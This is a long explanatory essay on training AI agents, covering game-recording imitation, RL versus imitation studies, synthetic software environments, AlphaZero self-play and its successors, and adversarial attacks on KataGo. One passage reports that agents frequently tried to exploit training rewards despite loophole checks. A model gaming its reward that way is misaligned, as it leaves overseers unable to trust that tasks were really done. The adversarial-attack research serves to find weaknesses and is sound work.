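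Earlier training on other games raised NitroGen's success rate by a relative average of 10 per cent in one held-out game and 25 per cent in another. With 30 hours of data from the second, a role-playing game, the relative gain was 52 per cent in combat but only 5 per cent in tasks specific to that game. NitroGen reacts to a single frame and can't follow instructions or plan far ahead, so mostly quick reactions carried over. *Game-TARS* (2025) reports broader transfer from a model that also trained on written reasoning. The model could play unfamiliar browser games without fine-tuning, although the researchers had to pause the games while it chose actions.

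By September 2026, leading models were far better at using computers than these experiments would suggest. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters the model could fill out forms and navigate web pages, often at superhuman speed. This doesn't show that recordings are enough, because, according to Standard Intelligence, such agents are usually fine-tuned on screenshots that contractors have annotated and then trained with RL on particular tasks.

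### Does RL add abilities or bring them out?

If RL mainly brings out what a model already learned from people, then internet data supply most of an agent's ability. If RL adds a lot, they supply only a starting point. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to settle this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

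pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Models solved more problems on the first attempt after RL with verifiable rewards, but the original models caught up with the trained ones and then overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. This happened in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems within 128 attempts before RL than after it. In another training run, success at the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts fell.

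Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on 25 problems it rarely got right, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The original models also gave high probabilities to the solutions the models wrote after RL. The researchers concluded that RL had made the models more likely to use reasoning they were already capable of, and had narrowed the range of that reasoning.

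Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's written solutions, raised the success rate at every number of attempts. So the right recordings could add abilities that RL did not add in these experiments.

This result is less relevant to agents than it may seem. A model that solves a problem only 1 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it within 256 attempts, so pass@256 counts many unreliable skills as abilities. On long tasks, the same test can miss skills that a model has. In the earlier example of a 20-step task, the model that got each step right half the time would have only about a one in 4,000 chance of succeeding within 256 attempts, so it would seem to lack the ability. If RL then made each step reliable enough for the model to succeed regularly, it would appear to have created a new ability, even though it had only strengthened existing skills.

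Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that interaction over many turns might let RL go further. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this on questions that require two searches in sequence, such as finding who directed a film and then where that person comes from. They gave a seven-billion-parameter model 64 attempts at each of 100 questions. It solved 77 before any further training, 81 after RL, and only 73 after imitating expert searches on the same training questions.

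The researchers see this as proof that RL expands what agents can do, but the effect is small. After RL, the model solved five questions it had failed before and failed one it had solved. If RL had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 22 per cent of the time. On a set of mathematics problems unrelated to the training, the model gained three and lost three, which gives an idea of the noise. The evidence that RL beats imitation is stronger, because the RL model solved nine questions that the imitation-trained model failed, and the reverse happened only once. But the imitation-trained model learned from just 200 demonstrations, which the researchers constructed from annotations, so this isn't a fair test of imitation in general. Zhai and colleagues also found that RL worked mainly by favouring search strategies the model already used, which is close to what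 Yue and colleagues believe.

The order of the training tasks may matter too. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL can take a model beyond its original abilities if it follows a curriculum. With a good sequence of tasks, success on easier ones could help the model occasionally solve harder ones, and RL could then reinforce solutions that the original model almost never produced.

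The Minecraft experiments of 2022 had already shown how far imitation followed by RL can go and where it can stop. Before RL, the VPT policy never smelted iron, let alone made a diamond pickaxe. RL with a reward for each item along the way eventually taught it to make one, but only if the policy had first imitated more videos of the early game. Without that extra imitation, it learned everything up to building a furnace but not how to use it, probably because the policy was so unlikely to smelt iron that RL had no successes to reinforce.

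## Training agents in synthetic software environments

The 2023 commenter suggested that agents could get inexpensive practice from internet datasets or self-play. Developers now also use a third source, software that a language model writes for agents to practise in. Each of these synthetic environments contains data, tools that act on the data, and an automatic check of whether the agent has done its task.

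Synthetic software environments cost very little to make. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to write 1,000 environments at about $57 per hundred, whereas developers were paying $20,000 or more for a copy of a single website. But the synthetic environments aren't equivalent to website copies, because they have no pages to click through and the agent instead calls functions such as "search products" directly.

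The method also draws indirectly on internet data. A language model can write the software for a working shop because it learned about shops and programming by predicting a great deal of text about them. Another model can then learn to act in that shop.

### From an app to a tested task

Szot, Abnar and colleagues (2026) describe SynthAPI, a pipeline they developed at Apple, in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes everything in it, without internet access. One example task is "buy a red mug".

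The model begins with a description of a shopping app, including a list of things a customer can do, such as returning an item or applying a promo code. It then designs the database, defining the format of the records for products, stock, customers, addresses, carts and orders, but not yet creating any records. Next it writes the tools, which are Python functions for tasks such as searching the products or creating an order. These functions can only create, read, update or delete records, so the system can log every change.

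The model then picks a few of the listed activities and writes an instruction that uses them. The instruction has to be short but complete enough that the agent never needs to ask for details. The next step is to write a check, a program that compares the database before and after the agent's work and returns true or false. In the mug example, the program might look for a new order that contains a red mug.

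Only now does the model fill the database. It adds what the task requires, here a red mug and a customer account, and then extra records to make the task harder, such as similar products and old orders. Finally it writes a solver, a program that completes the task with the same tools the agent will have. The system keeps the task only if

check(starting data) = 0 and check(data after the solver has run) = 1

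The task must therefore start out unfinished, and at least one sequence of tool calls must finish it. A check can meet both conditions and still test the wrong thing. For example, if it accepted an order containing any mug, an agent could pass by buying one of the wrong color. The same model also writes the instruction, the check and the solver, so the check and the solver may reflect the same misreading of the instruction.

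The agent has a harder job than the solver. The model could see the whole database when it wrote the solver, but the agent has to find out which apps exist, what tools they offer and how each tool works. Half of the apps have 144 tools or more. The agent fails if it doesn't declare the task complete within 32 steps.

This setup avoids most of the problems of practising on live websites. If an agent orders a mug, no one ships it, and the system can restore the database exactly. Many agents can also practise at once. Wang and colleagues ran 1,024 separate copies of their environments at every training step.

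### Tasks too hard for the model that wrote them

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a pipeline in which a model creates tasks for training agents. The model collects data from the web, writes tools for using the data, and proposes a simple task with a solution and a way to check it. It then makes the task harder step by step, writing more tools if the task needs them.

One of the resulting tasks resembles the trip to Vienna. A traveller wants a three-day itinerary from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants must have at least four stars, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The limits are looser if the hotel is cheaper.

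Finding a plan that satisfies all of a task's requirements takes a long search, but a short program can check a finished plan. This is why a model can write useful tasks that it can't reliably do. On a sample of 50 tasks, the model that wrote them succeeded at the first attempt 12 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 succeeded 62 per cent of the time.

The Hangzhou task leaves out much of what made the trip to Vienna difficult. The agent only looks things up and submits a plan, so fares don't rise while it decides, and it can't get stuck with a non-refundable room. Apple's environments involve more action, since about 60 per cent of their tools change the data.

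A task can also be too hard for a model to learn from. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. In Wang and colleagues' training, each model failed every attempt at about a quarter of the tasks.

### How far the skills carry over

To test transfer, DeepSeek took a model that had not yet had RL, trained it by RL on the synthetic tasks alone, and evaluated it on three benchmarks with tools it had not practised with. In Tau2Bench, an agent handles customer requests for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe test whether an agent can use services such as databases and maps through a common standard for connecting models to tools.

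The model improved on all three benchmarks. DeepSeek plots the gains and calls them substantial. It compared the model with an earlier release, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose RL in agent environments covered only search and programming and brought no improvement on these benchmarks.

Search and programming tasks, which used real tools, made up about 75,000 of the 85,000 agent tasks for the finished DeepSeek-V3.2, while synthetic tasks made up 5 per cent. Practice with real tools evidently doesn't carry over to every other kind of tool, and a fairly small set of varied, invented tasks can help where it doesn't. But the two models already differed before RL, so other differences in training may explain part of the result.

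Wang and colleagues trained much smaller models, from the Qwen3 family, by RL on 526 of their environments. The eight-billion-parameter model improved from 54 to 66 per cent on BFCL (a test of tool use), from 26 to 33 per cent on Tau2Bench, and from 7 to 11 per cent on MCP-Universe.

The largest gain was on BFCL, but it is weak evidence of agency because success rose by 27 points on the tasks that needed the fewest tool calls and by only one point on those that needed the most. *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) later retested the same model on a newer version of BFCL and found a different pattern.

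| Test | Wang and colleagues: before RL | After RL | Dong and colleagues: before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, single-turn ("non-live") | 59.6% | 80.4% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| BFCL, single-turn ("live") | 58.0% | 72.4% | 80.9% | 80.5% |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 43.9% | 45.0% | 35.4% | 34.9% |
| Tau2Bench | 26.4% | 33.5% | 26.2% | 34.4% |

In the second set of tests, the original model was already good at single-turn tasks, and RL made no difference there. The test format may explain why the results differ. Wang and colleagues required models to reach every tool through two general commands, which the original model may have handled badly. If so, much of the gain on BFCL came from learning the format. The improvement on Tau2Bench is more convincing, because two competing teams found it and the benchmark involves long conversations. On MCP-Universe, which uses real services, the percentages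 imply a gain of only eight or nine tasks out of about 180.

Both teams found that transfer depends on the number of environments. When Wang and colleagues trained their smallest model on only ten environments, it became much worse at the benchmarks, probably because it had learned the peculiarities of those ten. It improved with 100 environments and improved further with 526.

Dong and colleagues trained a model in up to 1,978 environments that they built around data from the web. Its average score in four areas rose from 18.4 per cent without any environments to 38.5 per cent with all of them, and most of the gain came from the first 500. About half of the total gain came from web search, where the score rose from 7 to 47 per cent. The researchers had first trained the model to imitate 40,000 trajectories by a stronger one, so the gain did not come from RL alone.

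### More tasks or more variety

A developer who can afford a certain number of tasks has to decide how to spend them. They could go into new apps, new instructions for the same apps, or new starting data for the same instructions. Szot and colleagues trained 849 models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on different selections from 458,752 tasks in 64 apps. They then fitted this scaling law:

P = σ(c₀ + c₁ log₂(A · S · D)) · σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ T)^ν

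Here A is the number of apps, T the number of instructions per app, and S the number of different starting databases per instruction, so the total number of tasks is A · T · S. D measures the amount of data in each database on a scale from 1 (the bare minimum) to 4 (many irrelevant records). σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. P is the model's score on a scale where 0 is its performance before training and 1 is the best result by any trained model. The remaining letters are constants, which the researchers fitted separately for each model size.

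The factor with A, S and D sets a ceiling, and the factor with T determines how close the model gets to it. For the nine-billion-parameter model, going from 8 to 16 instructions per app raises the T factor from 0.65 to 0.76, but going from 512 to 1,024 raises it only from 0.975 to 0.985. By then the model is almost at its ceiling, which more instructions can't raise.

Two mixtures of 32,768 tasks each show the effect. With 32 apps, 1,024 instructions per app, one database per instruction and a D of 2, the law predicts a score of 0.75. With 64 apps, 128 instructions per app, four databases per instruction and a D of 4, it predicts 0.83. The researchers trained models on both mixtures, and those trained on the more varied one scored higher on every benchmark, but usually not by much. For the nine-billion-parameter model, the difference was 3 points on the harder part of AppWorld, which simulates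 the apps on a person's phone, and 7 points on new apps from Apple's pipeline.

The best number of apps depended on the number of tasks. With up to 512 tasks, eight apps worked best, perhaps because the model needed enough practice with each set of tools to learn from it. From about 4,000 tasks, 64 apps were clearly better. Extra databases followed a similar pattern. The models weren't limited by having exhausted the apps, because even 1,024 instructions typically used only about half of an app's tools.

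To see whether the law could predict larger training runs, Szot and colleagues fitted it without the quarter of runs that had used the most computation. Some of the excluded runs used 16 times as much as any run in the fit. The law's average error on the excluded runs was 0.0285 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.1706 for a law based only on the number of tasks. This is good evidence that variety matters within Apple's pipeline. The evidence beyond it is weaker, since the scores came only from AppWorld and Apple's own new apps, but a smaller experiment with another team's data did confirm that more apps help once there are enough tasks.

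In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent learns to cope with unfamiliar environments only if its training includes many different sets of rules. They define an environment by its rules, which determine what an agent can do, how the world responds, and what the agent observes. This is a stricter standard of variety, because new goals or starting data don't change the rules and so don't count as new environments. A new program doesn't count either if the agent couldn't tell it from an old one by acting in it.

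Apple's results support this only partly. Under its law, doubling the databases counts the same as doubling the apps, and the law still predicts well even though new data don't change the rules. But the AppWorld tests may not involve very unfamiliar rules, because they, like the training apps, consist of records that an agent finds and changes. Counting environments may overstate their variety for the same reason. Wang and colleagues found no duplicated functions across their environments, but a shop and a clinic's appointment system can share no code and still require much the same behaviour.

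### What Apple's models learned from

Szot and colleagues used imitation learning. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, attempted each task up to four times, and the researchers trained their models to predict the reasoning and actions in its first successful trajectory. They used the environments to record these attempts and filter out the failures. They did not use RL because running it for hundreds of models would have cost too much. The best mixture of tasks for RL might be different.

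The recordings do avoid the problem of the prize and the frog, in which an expert acts on information the learner can't see. GLM-5.2 had the same prompt and tools as the models that later imitated it, so it had to look up the mug's identification number too. If Apple had used the solvers' programs as demonstrations, the models might have learned to use such numbers without looking them up.

Training on the full set of tasks raised the nine-billion-parameter model's score on the harder part of AppWorld from 26 to 77 per cent, and the 27-billion-parameter model's from 62 to 82. Every training task used a single app, whereas AppWorld's tasks can require several, so what the models learned generalised beyond the training tasks.

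However, Apple used AppWorld as the model for how its agents act, so part of the gain may again come from familiarity with the format. On ASTRA-Bench, another test of personal assistants, the nine-billion-parameter model improved only from 72 to 77 per cent. The largest model improved from 80 to 82 per cent. After training on the better mixture of 32,768 tasks, it scored slightly lower than before. A strong model may have little left to learn from imitating GLM-5.2 on such tasks, but it might still gain more from RL.

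### Faulty environments and missing users

Environments written by a model contain many bugs. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 review 100 of their environments, it found at least one bug in 74 and judged that bugs made 14 per cent of the tasks impossible. The researchers also inspected the bugs themselves and traced 44 per cent to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle. Only about 4 per cent of attempts in training ran into an error, and a model can evidently learn from an environment despite its flaws.

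Faulty checks may be worse, because they can reward the wrong behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model with three ways of scoring its attempts. The model scored 30 per cent on Tau2Bench when a program was the only judge, 26 per cent when GPT-5 judged from the trajectory alone, and 33 per cent when GPT-5 could also see how the database had changed. But GPT-5.1 was not fully consistent as a judge in a separate test. It scored each attempt five times, and all five verdicts agreed for only about 91 per cent of attempts.

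Even the reward for correct formatting, which penalised any reply that wasn't a proper tool call, made the trained model worse at recognising when no tool was suitable. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek-AI (2026) reports using separate agents to look for loopholes in programming tasks before training, but says that agents still frequently tried to exploit the reward.

The environments from Apple and from Wang and colleagues also lack a user. The assistant on the trip to Vienna might have to ask the traveller for another 30 euros, but an agent whose instructions are always complete never practises asking. To provide that practice, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mock Worlds, Real Skills*, remove details from the instructions and have a language model play both the user and the tools. An agent might be told only that a checkout service keeps failing, and have to ask the simulated user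 to find out that somebody has just installed a new version.

A tool simulated by a language model can give inconsistent answers, such as a different price each time it is called. Lyu and colleagues therefore keep a list of earlier calls and answers for the simulator to reuse. Programs with a database are already consistent, and they seem to be better for training. Wang and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model fell from 37 to 31 per cent on Tau2Bench when it was trained with tools simulated by GPT-5, but rose to 39 per cent when the tools ran as code. The two approaches could be combined, for example by using a program to run a shop and a language model to play the customer.

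### From benchmarks to real use

Most of the tests in these experiments are also artificial. AppWorld's apps are simulations, and DeepSeek had its own model play the customers in Tau2Bench. An agent that does well in a simulation it wasn't trained in has shown transfer, but both simulations may lack the same features of real work. In their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) consider methods for testing whether an environment works correctly to be well established. They find much less research on whether environments resemble the real thing, and list the match between simulation and reality as an open problem.

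DeepSeek has tried to narrow this gap by starting from real use. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, employees and outside partners used the model in their daily work and volunteered records of what happened. The developers then wrote imitations of the business software that appeared in the records, and reconstructed situations in which the model had failed for it to practise. This could bring in some of the awkward cases that Arvind Narayanan thinks AI systems often have to learn about inside real organisations. After a case occurs just once in real work, the model can practise it thousands of times.

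DeepSeek credits better data and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains" from post-training, since it introduced no new training algorithms. It also says the model can complete more than 95 per cent of real-world tasks. Neither statement separates the effect of synthetic practice from that of real records, or compares gains on benchmarks with gains in real work.

A direct comparison would give real users two versions of an agent that differed only in whether they had been trained in synthetic environments. Cursor compared versions of its programming agent in this way, but it measured the effect of training on real interactions instead.

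## How AlphaZero's self-play works and what it requires

The 2023 commenter said that training like AlphaZero's self-play would be frightening if its results carried over to the real world. DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess but no human games, and it started by playing random moves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that after four hours of training it was stronger than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion. So the method needs neither recordings of people nor slow practice in the world, but it relies on several features of board games that most real tasks lack. Later systems did without some of these features, and their results suggest how much each one matters.

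### How the search picks a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. Given a position s, the network returns a probability p for each possible move and a value v, which forecasts the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). The search uses these quick estimates to look ahead.

In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before each move. A simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play. At each position on the way, it takes the move a with the highest value of

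Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

which is the form of the rule in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025). Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. P(s, a) is the network's probability for the move, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N(s) is the number of visits to the position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried, like the one UCB gives to rarely pressed buttons, except that it is larger for moves the network considers likely.

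A simulation ends when it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network evaluates that position, and the search updates the average value and visit count of each move that led there, counting what is good for one player as bad for the other.

Suppose White has three possible moves, the search has run 100 simulations, and c is 1.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
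| A | 0.60 | 79 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | −0.20 | 0.333 | 0.133 |

The next simulation tries B, although A has the better average so far. If the new position gets a value of 0.65, B's average rises to 0.08 and the search tries B again. If the value is −0.65, B's average falls to 0.015 and the search goes back to A.

### How the search improves the network

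After 800 simulations, the visit counts might be 200 for A, 580 for B and 20 for C. AlphaZero turns them into probabilities, π, of 25, 72.5 and 2.5 per cent, and picks its move at random with those probabilities. It then does the same for Black, and so on until the game ends with a result z of 1, 0 or −1. Every position from the game becomes a training example. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

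(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the forecast of the result. If the network gave White's position a value of 0.1 and White won, this term is 0.81. The second term measures how far the network's move probabilities were from the search's. In the example it is 1.06, and it would fall to 0.67 if the network matched the search exactly. The last term, which has its own constant c, keeps the parameters small.

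The second term is the pretraining formula again, except that the search produces the data to be predicted instead of a human writer. AlphaZero's network therefore learns to predict which moves its own search will favour and who will win, and the reward affects it only through those two targets. It becomes a strong player instead of a good mimic because its data comes from its own search and self-play games.

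The search finds better moves than the network alone because it checks the network's first guesses against their consequences. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) reports the difference for AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that learned Go in nearly the same way. When the program simply played the move its network gave the highest probability, it had a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale used in chess. With search, its rating was 5,185. A gap that size means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

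The network is then trained to predict immediately the answer that the search needed many simulations to find. The next search starts from the network's better guesses, so it produces better training targets. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) describes a similar method, calling the search the expert and the network the apprentice. The apprentice can improve only while the expert is better than it, and only as far as it succeeds in imitating the expert.

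Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves in recorded human games. It predicted 54 per cent of professional players' moves correctly, compared with 49 per cent for the network that learned from self-play. Yet within a day of training, the program trained by self-play could beat the one trained on human games.

A predictor couldn't get much stronger than AlphaZero just by learning from a record of how AlphaZero improved. Suppose somebody recorded games from every version, from its first random play up to grandmaster strength, and trained an ordinary predictor on them. The predictor could probably imitate any version it had seen. To become much stronger than the last one, it would have to find out which moves are better than the recorded ones, and the record doesn't contain that information. It would need to search and play for itself, as AlphaZero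 does.

### Forty-four million games in nine hours

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours of training, or about 1,360 games a second. It spent 40 milliseconds on each move. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual length of a chess game as 80 moves, so a game took a little over three seconds. Played one after another, the games would have taken about four and a half years, so DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to play thousands at once.

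People would need far longer than AlphaZero to play 44 million games. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues report a later 1,000-game match against Stockfish, in which AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. Each side had three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move. If two people used all of that time, one game would last about six hours and 20 minutes, and 44 million games would take about 32,000 years. Even at ten minutes a game, they would take more than 800 years.

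AlphaZero also learned more from each game than a language model learns from a long task with one reward at the end. Each position gave the network a target for its move probabilities, much as each token does in pretraining. The result of each game was informative too, because an equally strong opponent kept the odds even however strong the program became. (Draws, which are common in strong chess, reduce this benefit somewhat.)

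### What chess provides

| Condition | In chess | On the trip to Vienna |
|---|---|---|
| Exact and cheap rules | A computer can work out the position after any move almost instantly | No one knows exactly how a fare will change, and each page takes seconds to load |
| A clear result | The rules settle who won | A program can check the bookings but not whether the traveller likes the hotel |
| An equally strong opponent | A copy of the program | There is no opponent, and prices and dates set the difficulty |
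| Two players with opposed interests | One player's win is the other's loss | The hotel and the traveller both want a booking but disagree about the price |
| Free restarts | The program sets up the pieces again | The non-refundable room stays paid for |

The rules have to be quick to apply because the search uses them constantly. At 800 simulations a move, an 80-move game involves about 64,000 simulations, and AlphaZero's whole chess training involved nearly three trillion. If the travel assistant had to load a web page for each simulation, at two seconds a page, it would need about 27 minutes to choose a single click. It would also have to make real bookings to see their results.

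When two players have opposed interests, so that one's gain is the other's loss, there is a best strategy that guarantees a certain result against any opponent. A program that practices against copies of itself can therefore, in principle, prepare for every opponent. With partners or more than two players, no strategy offers that guarantee, because the best action depends on what the others do.

### MuZero learns the rules

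DeepMind's MuZero showed that the search doesn't need exact rules. AlphaZero used the rules inside its search to work out the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero replaced all three with a learned model (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). The model converts what the program observes into an internal state, then predicts how each possible action would change that state and what reward would follow.

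Training requires only that the internal state lead to accurate predictions of moves, values and rewards, so the state doesn't have to resemble a board or screen, and the model can ignore anything irrelevant to those predictions. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and did slightly better at Go. It also set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games, where AlphaZero's method had no rules to use in its search.

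However, search helped much less in the Atari games. In Go, MuZero played as well as a program that searched with the exact rules, even when it searched for ten seconds a move, about 100 times as long as in training. In the Atari games, longer searches brought only small gains, which stopped at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues presume that the learned model was less accurate there.

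MuZero still needed a great deal of practice, since it learned its model from its own play. It trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. A version that went back over its old games with an improved network used 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, but its median score was about a third as high. A travel assistant that learned a model of an airline's website this way would first have to make a great many bookings.

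### Hidden information and bigger games

OpenAI Five, a 2019 system, played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes fight on a map. Unlike chess players, who see the whole board, each team sees only the area near its own units. A game takes about 20,000 steps. A network chose each action directly, without tree search. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, with extra rewards for things like collecting resources, because the reward for winning came too late to guide learning by itself. It played 80 per cent of its games against its current self and 20 per cent against older versions.

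After 180 days of training over ten months, OpenAI Five beat the world champions two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it, and it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, counting the many that opponents abandoned as wins. The game was somewhat simplified. OpenAI Five supported only 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written rules decided some things, such as the order in which heroes bought items.

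The environment also changed during training, as the real world does. The game's developer released new versions, and OpenAI changed what the network could observe and do. Starting again each time would have cost too much, so Berner and colleagues developed ways to transfer the old network's skills to a new one, which they used more than 20 times. Self-play therefore worked despite hidden information and long games, but these made it far more expensive than it was for chess.

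StarCraft II, in which each player builds an economy and an army, exposed a different weakness of self-play. One strategy may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first, a cycle that DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares to rock-paper-scissors. A program that always trains against its latest version may switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating its previous version each time without making progress.

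DeepMind's solution was a league of agents. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained main agents to beat every agent in the league, including past versions. They also trained "exploiters" to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. After 44 days the league had produced almost 900 players, and AlphaStar's final agents ranked above 99.8 per cent of human players.

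AlphaStar couldn't have learned StarCraft through self-play from scratch. An agent has around 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before it learns whether it won. A player who is good with ground troops will do worse at first after switching to aircraft, so an agent is unlikely to discover by trial and error that aircraft can be better. Vinyals and colleagues therefore began by training the agents to imitate recorded human games, which put them above 84 per cent of players. During self-play, they penalised the agents for moving too far from human behaviour. OpenAI later used a similar penalty in Minecraft.

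By 2019, DeepMind had combined the commenter's two sources of easily collected experience, internet recordings and self-play, to produce an agent that was excellent at a complicated game. But nothing the agent had learned would transfer to any other task.

### Partners and negotiators

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. In 2021, researchers at Meta trained an agent called DORA to play versions without conversation, using self-play and no human data. DORA was superhuman in a two-player version, where the players' interests are opposed. With seven players, its style of play was incompatible with that of agents trained on human games, because it had learned conventions that worked only if the other players followed them too.

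Meta's next system, Cicero, also had to negotiate in writing. The researchers trained it on records of about 125,000 human games, around 40,000 of which included messages. They still used self-play to improve its strategy, but kept that strategy close to how people play. In 2022 Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average, and ranked in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game. From the human data it learned what other people were likely to do and what they would understand, which it could not have learned by playing copies of itself.

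The same problem appears when players' interests are fully shared. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained by self-play worked very well with copies of themselves, but they did worse with people than agents that had practised with a model of human play. A self-trained agent whose partner always stepped to the left may walk into a person who steps to the right.

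But human data wasn't essential in this case. In 2021, Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind trained many separate agents by self-play and kept earlier, less skilled versions of each. They then trained a new agent to work with all of them. People scored higher with this agent than with one trained alongside a model of human play, and they preferred it as a partner. Variety among the training partners made up for the lack of human data, at least in a small simulated kitchen. Variety seems less likely to be enough in negotiation, where an agent has to use words the way people do.

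### Losing to weak opponents

In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed that self-play can leave large gaps in a program's skill even in Go, where opposed interests and exact rules should suit it best. They trained attacking programs specifically to beat KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned largely by AlphaZero's method. The best attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, but the attacker was so weak in general that human amateurs could beat it.

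The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't defend the ring until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the attack and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

A perfect Go player couldn't lose this way, since the best strategy works against anyone. But self-play trains a program mainly in the positions that it and its copies reach, and strong players rarely build such rings of stones. Playing equally strong opponents makes learning efficient but leaves many unusual positions unexplored. Recordings of good drivers have a similar gap, because they rarely include the situations that good drivers avoid.

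In 2024, Tseng and colleagues tested three programs meant to fix this weakness: a version of KataGo that had practised on positions with such rings, another that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a third with a different network design. Some of them stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same trick. AlphaStar's exploiters were meant to find weaknesses like this during training. However, Vinyals and colleagues note that their tests didn't measure how well AlphaStar would resist repeated attempts to exploit it, because its human opponents didn't know who they were playing.

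An assistant that acts in the world may therefore perform well on average and still be easy to fool, because a dishonest hotel owner, for example, needs to find only one misleading offer that it always accepts.

### AlphaProof and mathematics

Most of AlphaZero's conditions also hold outside games, in formal mathematics. Lean, a proof-checking language, determines exactly which steps in a proof are valid. In DeepMind's AlphaProof, from 2024, a position is a list of what remains to be proved, and a move is the next step in the proof. Lean applies the step, lists what remains, and confirms when the proof is complete. A failed attempt wastes only computing time.

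AlphaProof combined a pretrained language model with AlphaZero-style search and learning. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. With a second system for geometry, it scored 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants have nine hours.

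When a copy of a program can't supply the challenge, something else has to generate tasks of suitable difficulty. This is the case in mathematics, which has no opponent. DeepMind used a language model to turn about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to prove or disprove. When a problem was too hard, AlphaProof generated many variations of it and trained on those, so that solving the easier ones could help it solve the original.

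### Can an agent search the real world?

AlphaZero's way of reaching a goal could arguably work almost anywhere, given a model that predicts what each action will lead to. For most of the world, nobody has a model good enough to search, which may be why AlphaZero can beat anyone at chess but can't book a flight. Some people conclude more broadly that agency at chess is a different ability from agency in the world.

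The evidence favours the specific version. AlphaProof could apply AlphaZero's general method to theorem proving because Lean supplied an exact model. MuZero used the same algorithm in Go and Atari games, but search helped less in Atari, where its model was probably less accurate.

A model's errors add up over a long plan, as an agent's own mistakes do. Search can make this worse because it selects the plan with the best predicted result, and some plans look best only because the model is wrong about them. Suppose a model of the trip to Vienna occasionally predicts that a hotel will refund a non-refundable room. A search through 800 plans is quite likely to find and choose one that depends on that refund.

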